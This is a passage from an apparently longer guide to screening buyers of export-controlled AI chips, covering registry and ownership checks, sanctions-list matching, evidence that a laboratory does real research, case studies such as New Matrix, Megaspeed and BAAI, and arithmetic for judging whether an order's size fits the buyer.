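The next step is to check the institution's other names. The Research Organization Registry, a free database, gives many research institutions an identifier and lists their acronyms, alternative names and names in other languages. Most aliases are harmless. Sharif University, whose name the Iranian military's buyers borrowed, was called Aryamehr University before the 1979 revolution, and its Persian name can also be translated as "Sharif Industrial University". The result is reassuring if the licence, register, website and bank details all lead to one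 organisation, even if the English spelling varies. The buyer fails the check if it cannot supply a name in its own language or if the licence belongs to somebody else.

A registration number is more useful than a name because only one organisation should have it. The screener looks it up in the official register, since a scanned licence is easy to alter, and checks that the entry is active and matches the buyer's name and address. In China, the first two digits of the 18-character code also show what kind of body the buyer is: 91 for a company, 12 for a public institution such as a state university, and usually 52 for a private non-profit research body. A company can legally call itself an "institute", and many commercial laboratories do, but a buyer that calls itself a public research body should not have a code beginning with 91.

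A missing entry in the company register often has an innocent explanation. A materials science institute in Kuala Lumpur, for example, may have no registration number of its own because it is part of a university, and a public university may itself be absent from the register because it was created by statute. In that case, the records to check are the education ministry's list of recognised universities and the university's own directory. The university is also the legal person that has to sign for the institute.

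The registration date can mislead. A genuine spin-off may be three months old, while a diverter can buy an old, dormant company and rename it. The register's history of name and ownership changes is worth reading along with the date.

### Address and website

A buyer may have one address for official letters, another where people work and a third where the machines will run. In many countries the registered address only needs to accept post, so small companies use their accountant's or lawyer's. Thousands of honest companies therefore match the red flag about law offices and virtual offices, so the screener should ask for the other two addresses before drawing any conclusion. BIS makes the same allowance in its red flag about homes, which applies only if the customer offers no other location and orders more chips than one person could use.

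Maps and street photographs will show whether the building exists, which is worth checking because the Cadence case involved a nonexistent address. The best evidence that the institute is there usually comes from the building's directory, reception or property manager, and a telephone call takes little effort. If the manager has never heard of the tenant, or a different business occupies the room, the address has failed the check and the buyer needs to explain why.

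Shared addresses are harder to interpret. An incubator or science park may hold hundreds of young companies, and a large campus may hold both a listed military laboratory and a marine biology department. Any tenant can trigger the red flag for sharing an address with a listed party, even if the two are unrelated. Room numbers, telephone numbers and the name on the lease help to show whether two names belong to neighbours or to the same organisation. A match matters more when the address itself is on the Entity List. BIS began listing addresses without named parties in June 2024, starting with eight in Hong Kong that it associated with a high risk of diversion.

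A screener needs to read the laboratory's website in every language it has. One who cannot read Chinese or Arabic can use machine translation, because the aim is to compare facts such as founding dates and the names of directors, partners and parent bodies. If the Chinese page names a defence company as joint founder of the laboratory and the English page leaves it out, the discrepancy is serious. An English page that is four years out of date and lists a retired director is normal at small universities. Old copies of the site in the Internet Archive and the domain's registration date show whether the history it describes predates the hardware order.

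A good website is weak evidence that an institution is real, because anyone can now use AI to generate staff portraits, project descriptions and a plausible history in several languages within an hour. An almost empty website is a reason to look further, but many good scientists have never had time to write a fuller one.

### Directors, owners and the ultimate parent

To trace ownership, a screener looks up the buyer's shareholders, then the shareholders of any that are companies, using the register in each company's own country, until the chain ends in people, a government or a company with widely spread shares. Suppose a Hong Kong company owns 60 per cent of an institute in Singapore, and a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of the Hong Kong company. The Beijing company holds a majority at each link and can control the institute, so it would normally be the ultimate parent, and for AI chips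 the institute would count as Chinese. A screener who multiplies the stakes gets the Beijing company's economic interest, which is only 36 per cent, and will miss the Chinese parent if they stop when the figure falls below half.

A public university has no shareholders, so checking its ownership means finding out who supervises and funds it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises Northwestern Polytechnical University, the buyer of H200s in Xi'an, as well as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. For a charitable institute, the trustees and the largest donors take the place of owners.

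Company registers differ in how much they disclose about owners. Britain publishes the names of people who control more than a quarter of a company. Singapore publishes the names of direct shareholders but keeps its register of the people ultimately in control private. Delaware, where many American companies register, does not ask for the owners' names when a company is formed. If a register does not show who ultimately controls the buyer, the only option is to ask the buyer for a signed ownership chart with supporting documents. BIS treats a refusal to disclose the parent company's location as a red flag.

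Even a complete register can contain nominees, who hold shares or a directorship on behalf of someone else. A nominee may be a director of forty unrelated companies and have no background in any of their businesses. This is often innocent. Singapore, for example, requires each company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign founders hire one from a corporate services firm. The question to ask the buyer is who gives the nominee instructions.

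Companies can also be connected without owning one another. WireScreen used shared managers and identifiers, among other evidence, to find companies that may belong to China's AI supply chain but do not appear in the procurement records. A shared identifier, such as a telephone number or e-mail address that appears in two companies' filings, is only a lead, because one accountant may file for both.

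### Matching against the lists

The next step is to search the Consolidated Screening List for every name collected so far, including former names, directors, owners, the dealer and every consignee. This free tool covers the restricted-party lists of the US Commerce, State and Treasury departments, and it can look for approximate matches, which helps with transliterated names. Sellers outside the United States also have their own governments' lists to search, and Japan's trade ministry publishes a useful list of foreign organisations that it associates with weapons programmes.

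Approximate matching produces many false alarms, particularly for people. A director called Zhang Wei shares that name with a very large number of others. The screener compares addresses, registration numbers and dates of birth, and records why the match is or is not the same party. If they are the same, the consequence depends on the list. Treasury's main sanctions list is much stricter than the Entity List and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the people and companies on it.

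A clean result means only that none of the names searched is on a list today. The search cannot detect an alias that the government has not found, and while the rule on majority-owned affiliates is suspended, a listed company's subsidiary need not appear on a list either. A newly created company will almost always come back clean. The search therefore comes after the ownership check, which provides more names to search. Repeating it just before shipment catches names added to the lists since the order.

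### New Matrix

In 2026 the Trump administration cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 chips into AI computers, after a required Commerce Department review for national security risks. *New York Times* reporters then tried to find the company. Their report, carried in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), is a worked example of how to check a company's age, address and owners.

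New Matrix was 17 months old, so it was founded around June 2025. Its listed address, in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires dangling from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and a receptionist and a manager at the park's property management agency had no record of it. On 6 November its website showed no employees, vacancies or corporate history, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), a digest of the press coverage.

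New Matrix's ownership records point to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), another account of the same investigation, reports that two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with the fund. Searching the lists for "New Matrix" would not have revealed this connection, because the listed firm is two steps removed from it.

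These findings don't prove that New Matrix is a front. Appearing in a connected company's records is weaker evidence than being owned by it, and the analysts qualified their claim with "may". The bare wires could mean that the office was still being fitted out. Since China was restricting H200 imports, a company with permission to assemble them might have had no reason to hire anybody yet. The property manager's ignorance is harder to explain, although a sublet could account for it. The empty office is more serious because of the company's declared job. A holding company can operate from a letterbox, but one that assembles servers needs floor space, electricity and technicians somewhere, and no such place has been reported. As AiSeek notes, the company was licensed to assemble servers for another customer, and no report has identified that customer or shown that New Matrix received any chips.

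New Matrix did not respond to the *New York Times*. A BIS spokesman replied that the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and cited $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers. Nvidia's spokesman argued that China's armed forces had no good reason to rely on American chips, and pointed to Beijing's import restrictions. Neither spokesman addressed the empty office in the replies reported by Times of AI. BIS may have seen a lease or a customer contract in the licence application that reporters could not see, but it has not said so. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to check that companies followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

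It was the second such case. In September the *New York Times* had reported that Maginfra, another approved company, had an apparently unused office, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The approvals may have been hurried. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that a senior official pushed staff to grant H200 licences, sometimes over other agencies' objections. A seller can lawfully rely on a valid licence if it keeps to the terms, but the licence is poor evidence that the company has an office, and one visit to the address would have raised doubts.

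### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that has never claimed to be a laboratory, but it is the best public example of how far ownership tracing can go, and where it stops, because so many people have tried to trace its owners. C4ADS estimates that it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and describes a network of ultimate beneficial owners that "may have ties" to China.

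A company's date of incorporation can mislead. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) dates the company to 2015, when it was called 7Road International, which would place it before the chip controls of October 2022. But Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, reports that Alice Huang founded it in 2023 and that Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation. The *New York Times* investigation reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) explains the discrepancy. In 2023 a Chinese gaming and cloud company, 7Road, split off its overseas operation in Singapore and renamed it Megaspeed. The older legal entity therefore held a new business that had just left a Chinese parent, whose owners included China's central government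 and several local governments.

The split made the purchases possible, because a Chinese subsidiary would have needed a licence. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's sole owner was headquartered outside China and that nobody in China held shares.

Megaspeed's immediate owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company that owns all of it. AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Swiftdata's registered address is a unit where an interior design firm has worked for the past four years. Swiftdata moved its registration there in April 2026 from an office building across the city, according to Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026). A registered address can be just a place to receive mail, but a seller would want to know why the owner of a company with billions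 of dollars in hardware was using this one.

There is little public evidence about who owns Swiftdata. The C4ADS summary reports only possible ties, and 7Road's shareholders are evidence about the past. Investigators can also trace the financing. The *New York Times* could not establish where the billions for the chips came from, but Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, have since reported a financing link to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A financier is not an owner, but it may have a great deal of influence over the business or none, and a share register will not show which.

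It is also hard to establish who ran the company. It listed Huang as managing director in its filings for eight months, then removed her. But when BIS agents visited in June 2025, they interviewed her as chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). A letter from Senator Cotton's office gives that title to James Tan, a Singaporean who lives in Shanghai. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official Huang was "not as important" in the company as she made out. A screener relying on the register would have recorded a director with a Singapore passport and missed most of these conflicting accounts.

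The American and Australian affiliates look even stranger. Reuters found that their only listed officer was a 29-year-old man whose home address was a shop in a country town in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang's Home Address* (2026). He may have lived above the shop, and he may have been an ordinary nominee. Again, it would be useful to know who gave him instructions.

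Unlike New Matrix, Megaspeed had machines that inspectors could see. In October 2025, Nvidia's spokesman said staff had visited several times, most recently that week, and had "found no evidence of diversion". He said they had seen a small commercial cloud that US rules allowed. Thairath Online reports that these inspections accounted for all the chips on site. It adds that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, but that the number of chips imported did not match the data centres' apparent capacity. Both accounts could be true if many chips were in storage. The letter from Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Even so, storage would not explain why a cloud company had paid for machines it wasn't running.

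Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. A company can stop selling to a customer it believes innocent. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards. Most of its earlier chips had come through Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of Inspur, so a manufacturer's list covers only part of the market unless its resellers follow it too.

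Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In a statement of 23 December 2025, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found "no evidence of any violations". In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia says the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked". But the two US departments' statement of 16 November describes a criminal investigation that is still open, and announces no charges.

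Later that month, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the firms, Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of the chips for a loan, and that Shuoyao describes its relations with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg traced that rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Huang's link to the site does not show that Megaspeed, where she was an executive, supplied the chips.

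Even if Nvidia was right about the shareholders, knowing who owned Megaspeed would not have shown who was using its machines. The *New York Times* found that the company's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal at the time.

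## Checking that it does research

An institute can have a valid registration, a known owner and a real office, and still do no research. To find out whether it does any, a screener collects the institute's evidence and checks it with someone outside the institute. Academic publishers have more practice at this than chip sellers, because people regularly pose as researchers to get papers published. According to the *Trusted Identity Academic Publishing Report* (2024) from STM, the publishing industry's international association, publishers' internal investigations have found that identity theft and manipulation often play a part in breaches of research integrity.

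### What makes a sign worth checking

A webmail address is free, and a script can answer its messages, but an address that belongs to a person whom a university will vouch for is much harder to get. In *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, Lloyd (2026) uses this difference to argue that journals should verify their authors' identities. Lloyd runs a company that sells identity services, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but economists have long used the same reasoning. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing, but only if able students find it easier to get one.

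A sign that a laboratory is real is more useful the harder it is for a front to fake than for a real laboratory to show. Almost anyone can get a handsome logo, and a full external audit is expensive for fronts and real laboratories alike, so a seller who demands an audit will mostly lose customers with little money. Contact with the chief scientist's former employer is a more useful check, because a real laboratory can arrange it in five minutes, while a front would need the employer or the scientist to lie for it.

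Faking a research record takes time and other people's cooperation as well as money. AI can fill a website in an hour, but it hasn't made it any easier to backdate a published paper to 2019 or to persuade a professor at another university to vouch for a colleague who doesn't exist.

How much a front will spend depends on what it stands to gain. The university in Xi'an paid about double the usual price for its two H200s. At that premium, a diverter could make nearly $500,000, before expenses, on an order of sixteen. Lloyd expects small extra costs to ruin paper mills, which sell fabricated papers or authorship, because they create identities in bulk and need each one to be cheap. But a diverter needs only one good identity and can work on it for months. It can then use that identity again for a second order, so a seller should want stronger evidence as a customer's orders add up.

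### What a laboratory can show

Few laboratories could produce everything in this table, and a new one might manage only two or three items.

| Evidence | Cost to a real laboratory | Cost to a front | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with earlier careers | An e-mail or two | Nothing to copy a name; a lot to make the person confirm it | The researcher, at an address the buyer did not supply |
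| Papers that name the institute | Nothing if it has published; a year or more of work if it is new | Little for a preprint or a paper-mill article; years for a reviewed series | The journal or conference, and the corresponding author |
| Co-authors at other institutions | An introduction | An established outsider willing to lie | The co-author |
| Code and datasets with a history | Nothing if they are public; confidential work may have none | Little to copy; much more to attract real users over several years | Outside users, and archived copies |
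| Grants or investors | An award number or a letter | High, because the funder keeps its own records | The funder's database, or the investor's office |
| Recruitment | Little | Little | Students, past applicants, a university careers office |
| Ethics or safety approvals | Little where the work needs them; much computing work does not | Little to forge, but one telephone call can expose it | The committee that gave the approval |
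| ROR entry | A form and about six weeks, if several people have already published under its name | Several publications by several people | ROR's public record of the request |
| ORCID records | Minutes | Minutes, unless an institution made the entry | The institution that made it |

The best place to start is with the researchers, because a new laboratory may have no papers but must have staff. The screener picks two or three, including whoever will be responsible for the machines, and looks for them in records older than the institute, such as a doctoral thesis in a university library or a former employer's staff page. These records show that the researchers exist, but only the researchers can confirm that they work for the buyer, since anyone can copy a name onto a website.

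A message from a university address does not prove that the named researcher sent it. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports 94 fake profiles on OpenReview, a platform that AI conferences use to organise peer review. The holders of all 94 had confirmed that they controlled their e-mail addresses. In 92 cases the address belonged to a reputable university, according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review*. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, and the impostors or their accomplices had created some that resembled a real colleague's name. They wanted to give their own papers good reviews, and OpenReview blocked them before they did much damage. Shah estimates that about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake. A screener can guard against such impostors by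 looking up the researcher on the department's own page and writing to the address there, or by ringing the university's switchboard, instead of replying to the message that came with the order.

Papers are more useful as evidence when they name the institute consistently and were published before it sought the hardware. Two affiliations on one paper are normal, as are small variations in the English name. A screener should check the paper on the journal's or conference's own site, because a publication list on the buyer's website is only a claim. Lloyd points out that fraudulent authors tend to have either no earlier publications or far too many, because paper mills reuse an identity that works as much as they can. Honest beginners also have no earlier publications, so only an implausibly long record is much of a warning.

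A co-author at another institution is often the best person to ask about a laboratory, especially if they have worked with it for years and have a reputation to lose. The screener only needs to ask whether the co-author knows the group and roughly what it works on, and does not have to mention the order, which may be confidential, or suggest that anything is wrong. The answer also gives the seller an independent description of the research, which helps in judging whether the order suits it.

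Dates in a code repository can mislead, because they may come from the author's own computer. Evidence from people unconnected to the laboratory is better, such as bug reports, corrections, or a thesis written in another country using the dataset. Download counts and likes are weaker evidence, since people sell both.

Public funding is easy to confirm because the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the European Union all publish searchable databases of their grants, with the recipient's name and usually the amount. Private investors publish less, but an investor's office can confirm by telephone that it invested in a company. A laboratory may have a good commercial reason for not revealing its backers, but it should still be able to explain how it will pay for servers that cost half a million dollars.

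Job advertisements prove very little, because anyone can post one. Former doctoral students are much better evidence, because each spent years at the laboratory, and the university that awarded the degree keeps the thesis. Ethics and safety approvals matter only for some subjects. A group that trains models on hospital records should have permission from an ethics committee, whose office can say whether the reference number is genuine. Asking for such permission won't help when checking a group that simulates alloys, because it doesn't need any.

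### What the registries confirm

A listing in the Research Organization Registry (ROR) is modest evidence that an institution does research. ROR's *Journey of a Curation Request* (2025) explains that curators decline a new organisation if the only research it can point to is self-published, such as reports by its own "fellows" on its website, or if no papers name it as an affiliation or funder. They look for several publications by more than one person.

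An entry in ROR is limited evidence that an organisation does research. Anyone can request one, including people with no connection to the organisation, and the organisation need not be a legal entity, according to ROR's *Requesting registry updates*. ROR (2020) also stated that an entry implies nothing about an organisation's reputation or the quality of its research. However, requests are public, so a screener can see when someone requested the entry and which papers they offered in support. A request made years before the hardware order is better evidence than one made the month before.

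Many real laboratories are missing from ROR. The registry normally leaves out university departments and one-person organisations, and it includes a university's research institutes only if they are fairly independent or if papers often cite them without the university's name. The materials science institute in Kuala Lumpur might have no entry of its own, although its university would. Applications take four to six weeks to process, so a laboratory that has just applied will not appear either.

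ORCID gives researchers a free permanent number and a page for their career history. Creating a page takes a few minutes, and the researcher can enter any employer. A university can also add the affiliation itself, which ORCID calls a trust marker. The page shows who added each entry, and a screener who ignores this may mistake a researcher's own claim for one the university has confirmed. SCImago Lab's *ORCID Report III Institutional Trust Markers* (2026), which covers 9,720 institutions, found that affiliations entered by researchers still outnumber those added by institutions. Institutions that add more affiliations also tend to rank higher. A seller who insisted on trust markers would therefore favour well-known universities and add to the suspicion that obscure ones already face.

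According to ORCID, researchers can display a verified e-mail domain even if their institution has not connected its systems to ORCID. This helps someone at a small university, but it confirms only that the researcher controls an e-mail address there. The impostors on OpenReview could have passed the same test.

### Real laboratories with little to show

Safe Superintelligence would have done badly if scored on these signs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced it on a single page of plain text. It had no product and no published research. In September 2024, Reuters reported that it had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion.

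Yet a screener could have confirmed within a day that this was a real laboratory. The institution had almost no history, but its founders had long track records, and Sutskever's was among the best documented in the field. The screener could also have called the investors, who included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. The founders' fame makes this an easy case. Checking four unknown researchers with an equally bare website would take longer, but they too would have doctoral supervisors and former employers to contact.

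EleutherAI had the opposite gap, with research to show but no legal organisation behind it. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, an online chat service, who set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Some used pseudonyms. The group had no office or payroll and did not set up a non-profit organisation until early 2023, so for more than two years it would have failed nearly every test of legal existence. By then it had released the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and several models of its own, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Researchers elsewhere had used and criticised all of these, which is strong evidence that the group was doing real research.

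As a chat group, EleutherAI could not sign a contract, so nobody could have sold it a server in its own name. It trained its models largely on computing power from Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. If a sponsor had bought machines on its behalf, the seller would have had to check the sponsor as the purchaser and separately ask who in the group would control the machines.

These two cases add a condition to the rule: a missing sign counts against a buyer only if a real laboratory of the same kind would normally have it. A lack of publications needs explaining at a ten-year-old university centre but not at a three-month-old company. STM, the publishers' association, takes a similar view. Its *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends institutional log-ins and ORCID trust markers, with alternative routes for legitimate researchers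 who have neither. Lloyd warns that without such routes publishers risk "replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem".

A seller can let the laboratory choose which evidence to offer, as long as someone outside the laboratory can confirm much of it. If the work is confidential, the laboratory might invite one of the seller's engineers to visit and talk to the people who will use the machines. A video call is a weaker substitute than it was a few years ago, because someone who knows nothing about the subject can now read good answers off a screen as fast as the engineer can ask questions.

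### Institutes made for show

Recent efforts to create fake research institutes for propaganda have unintentionally tested the rule. None of the known examples tried to buy chips, but the same methods could also be used to fake a laboratory.

The International Burke Institute, whose website was registered in February 2025, presented itself as a community of experts and gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how people very likely working from Russia used ChatGPT to promote it on social media. The institute claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts, and it published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that was flattering to Russia. OpenAI examined 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration policy, appeared under the name and photograph of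 an Australian professor of food science.

Everything the institute displayed took little effort to produce. It had copied its articles and claimed ties to reputable people and organizations, and a screener who searched for a sentence from almost any article would have found the original. Its claims held up much worse when they needed another person's agreement. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF, which the site named as a partner, denied the partnership. The institute issued a heated, unsigned statement disputing press coverage, but did not address UNICEF's denial.

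A screener should not rely too much on a quick search. Brandt reports that, according to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting sites. A paper on such a site is therefore weak evidence unless someone has reviewed it or an author can be reached. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators. Meeting a representative therefore does not show that an institute does research.

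The Social Research Center was much harder to detect. OpenAI exposed it on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The centre described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives appeared to control the centre through a fabricated identity. They had recruited local people to do the research, apparently without revealing the Russian connection. OpenAI found that these employees seemed to have worked in good faith and that much of what the centre published was their original work.

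The institute could have passed nearly every check in the table. The researchers were real and would have said so, and a search for copied text would have found little. The operators had in effect funded a small research centre, which for desk research in the social sciences may cost no more than a few salaries. The rule still holds, but it shows only that research was going on, as it was here. The deception was about the person in charge. A screener should therefore confirm the earlier career of whoever directs the institute and signs for the goods, even when junior staff have passed their checks, since they can't be expected to know who is behind their employer.

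A front of this kind would find it harder to order AI servers, because interviews and reports about a diaspora do not require sixteen H200s. To make the order plausible, the operators would have to hire people who train models or run simulations, who cost more and would expect to use the machines. If the servers went somewhere else, these unwitting employees would be the people best able to notice. This is a good reason to get a researcher's name as well as a director's, and to ask the researcher a few weeks after delivery how the new machines are running.

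### A real laboratory that needs a licence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) would pass all of these checks. It is a non-profit institute that publishes its models for others to use. By its own count, reported in Chinese state media, it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets by March 2025, and the models had been downloaded more than 600 million times (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Even if these figures are too high, they describe far more output than any front has needed.

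The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on the Entity List on 25 March 2025. According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The notice gives these reasons for both organisations without specifying which did what. Their listed addresses include two rooms on the same floor of a Beijing building.

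BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked the US authorities to withdraw it, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). In the statement Cheng reports, BAAI stressed that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international discussions of AI safety. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks.

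Neither side's public case settles the dispute. BAAI's open publications are good evidence that it does civilian research, but they cannot rule out other work that it doesn't publish. BIS has released none of the facts behind its conclusion. Officials can list an organisation without proving a violation if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A majority of the committee that runs the list can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

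A seller does not have to decide who is right, because anything subject to US export rules, even an ordinary office computer, needs a licence to go to BAAI, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BAAI's later research does not change this. It released *Emu3.5* (2025), a model that works with images and text, seven months after the listing, and its work on an earlier version appeared in the journal *Nature*, as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* reports.

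BAAI's listing also names four aliases, one of which is "Zhiyuan". A match on that English spelling alone is weak evidence, because Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Zhiyuan College is a separate institution whose name uses different Chinese characters. A screener may also find that a laboratory has written a paper with a BAAI researcher. That does not put the laboratory on the list or make it an unlawful customer, but the seller should ask whether anyone from BAAI will use the machines, because BAAI may then be an end user, whoever signed the order.

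## Checking that the order fits the laboratory

Suppose a language technology institute in Lisbon has passed every check so far. It is registered, it has no owner in an embargoed country, and its twelve staff have published for years on language models for Portuguese. It then orders 32 servers with eight H200s each. Portugal is a close partner whose buyers need no licence for such chips, so no official will look at the order before it ships, and the seller alone must decide whether twelve people could use that much hardware.

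AI servers clearly suit an institute that studies language models, but BIS's guidance gives no method for judging the quantity. According to *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, a note on the guidance by the law firm A&O Shearman, skipping the recommended checks is not itself a violation, but BIS could hold it against the seller. For an order of this size, it is worth spending an hour calculating whether the quantity fits the institute's work.

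### What 256 chips can do

Thirty-two servers contain 256 chips, each of which performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second. (The headline figure on Nvidia's data sheet is twice as high, but it applies only to calculations in which half of certain numbers are zero. A screener who uses it will overstate the capacity.)

Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent of the theoretical speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, so 40 per cent is a fair assumption for a competent team. The cluster would then perform 256 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 10^17, useful operations a second.

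Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number) for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. Two of the six are used to predict the next token and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations. The Lisbon cluster would finish in about 410,000 seconds, or a little under five days.

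At that rate the institute could train more than 70 such models a year, but twelve people could not prepare the data for that many or study the results. Most small groups adapt existing models rather than train new ones from scratch. Adapting a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 22 minutes on a single server at the same efficiency.

These estimates can be off by a factor of two or three. A team new to large clusters may reach only 20 per cent of the theoretical speed, and failed runs and small experiments can use more computing than the final model. An order twice as large as the plan requires is therefore not suspicious, but one ten times as large needs an explanation.

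The electricity is easier to estimate. Nvidia's own eight-chip server, the DGX H200, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so thirty-two of them draw up to about 330. If cooling and other losses add 30 per cent, the total is around 425 kilowatts, which is more than the supply of any ordinary office for twelve people. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, that much power costs about $450,000 a year.

An eight-H200 server costs very roughly $250,000 to $350,000, depending on its memory and network cards, so the order comes to between $8 million and $11 million. As a rough check, the 750 servers in the Zheng case averaged about $227,000 each, although a fifth contained no controlled chips and the order predated the H200. Prices change quickly, so a seller should use its own figures.

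### What would make the order plausible

The order could still be genuine. Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion, and 256 chips would have been a modest purchase for it. The number of chips per employee is therefore a poor test, and the seller has to ask what the chips are for.

One good answer would be that the institute plans to train a larger model. With 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the same formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations, or about three months on the whole cluster. Including preliminary experiments and some failed runs, the institute could keep 256 chips busy for most of a year. The seller can then ask where the text will come from and what the group has trained before, since people who have trained even a small model can usually describe at length what went wrong.

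The rest of the order should suit the plan. To train one model, 256 chips have to exchange results constantly, which requires fast network switches, many cables and a large storage system. If the institute orders only bare servers, it should be able to show a supplier's quotation for the rest.

A research plan by itself is weak evidence, since AI can write a competent one in minutes and get the arithmetic right. The seller should compare it with figures that come from other organisations. The most useful figure is the power reserved in the institute's hosting agreement, a contract with a data centre for space, electricity and cooling. If the agreement reserves 50 kilowatts, the institute can run four of these servers but has no power for the other 28.

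A cluster of this size also needs at least one or two people who have managed one before, or a support contract with a company that has. Hosting at an assumed $200 a month per kilowatt would cost nearly $800,000 a year, and electricity is often extra, so the institute would need over $1 million a year on top of the purchase price. A funder can confirm whether it has agreed to pay that.

Suppose the Lisbon institute has a grant of $2 million, an agreement for 50 kilowatts, and a plan to train one 7-billion-parameter model a year and run many smaller experiments. An order for four servers would fit all three.

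| | Original order | Revised order |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | 32 servers, 256 chips | 4 servers, 32 chips |
| Approximate price | $8–11 million | $1–1.4 million |
| Load before cooling | About 330 kW | About 41 kW |
| Electricity a year at full load, with cooling | About $450,000 | About $56,000 |
| Time to train the 7-billion-parameter model | About 5 days | About 38 days |

The revised order leaves more than ten months of the year for experiments. If the institute ever needs its model in five days rather than 38, renting 256 chips for those five days would cost about $90,000, assuming $3 per chip per hour.

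The institute may have an innocent reason for asking for more than it needs. A dealer may have talked it into a bigger cluster, or it may have copied the specification from a richer laboratory's paper. If it accepts four servers, the seller has resolved the question about the other 28 but still doesn't know whether the four will stay in Lisbon.

### Who receives, pays and installs

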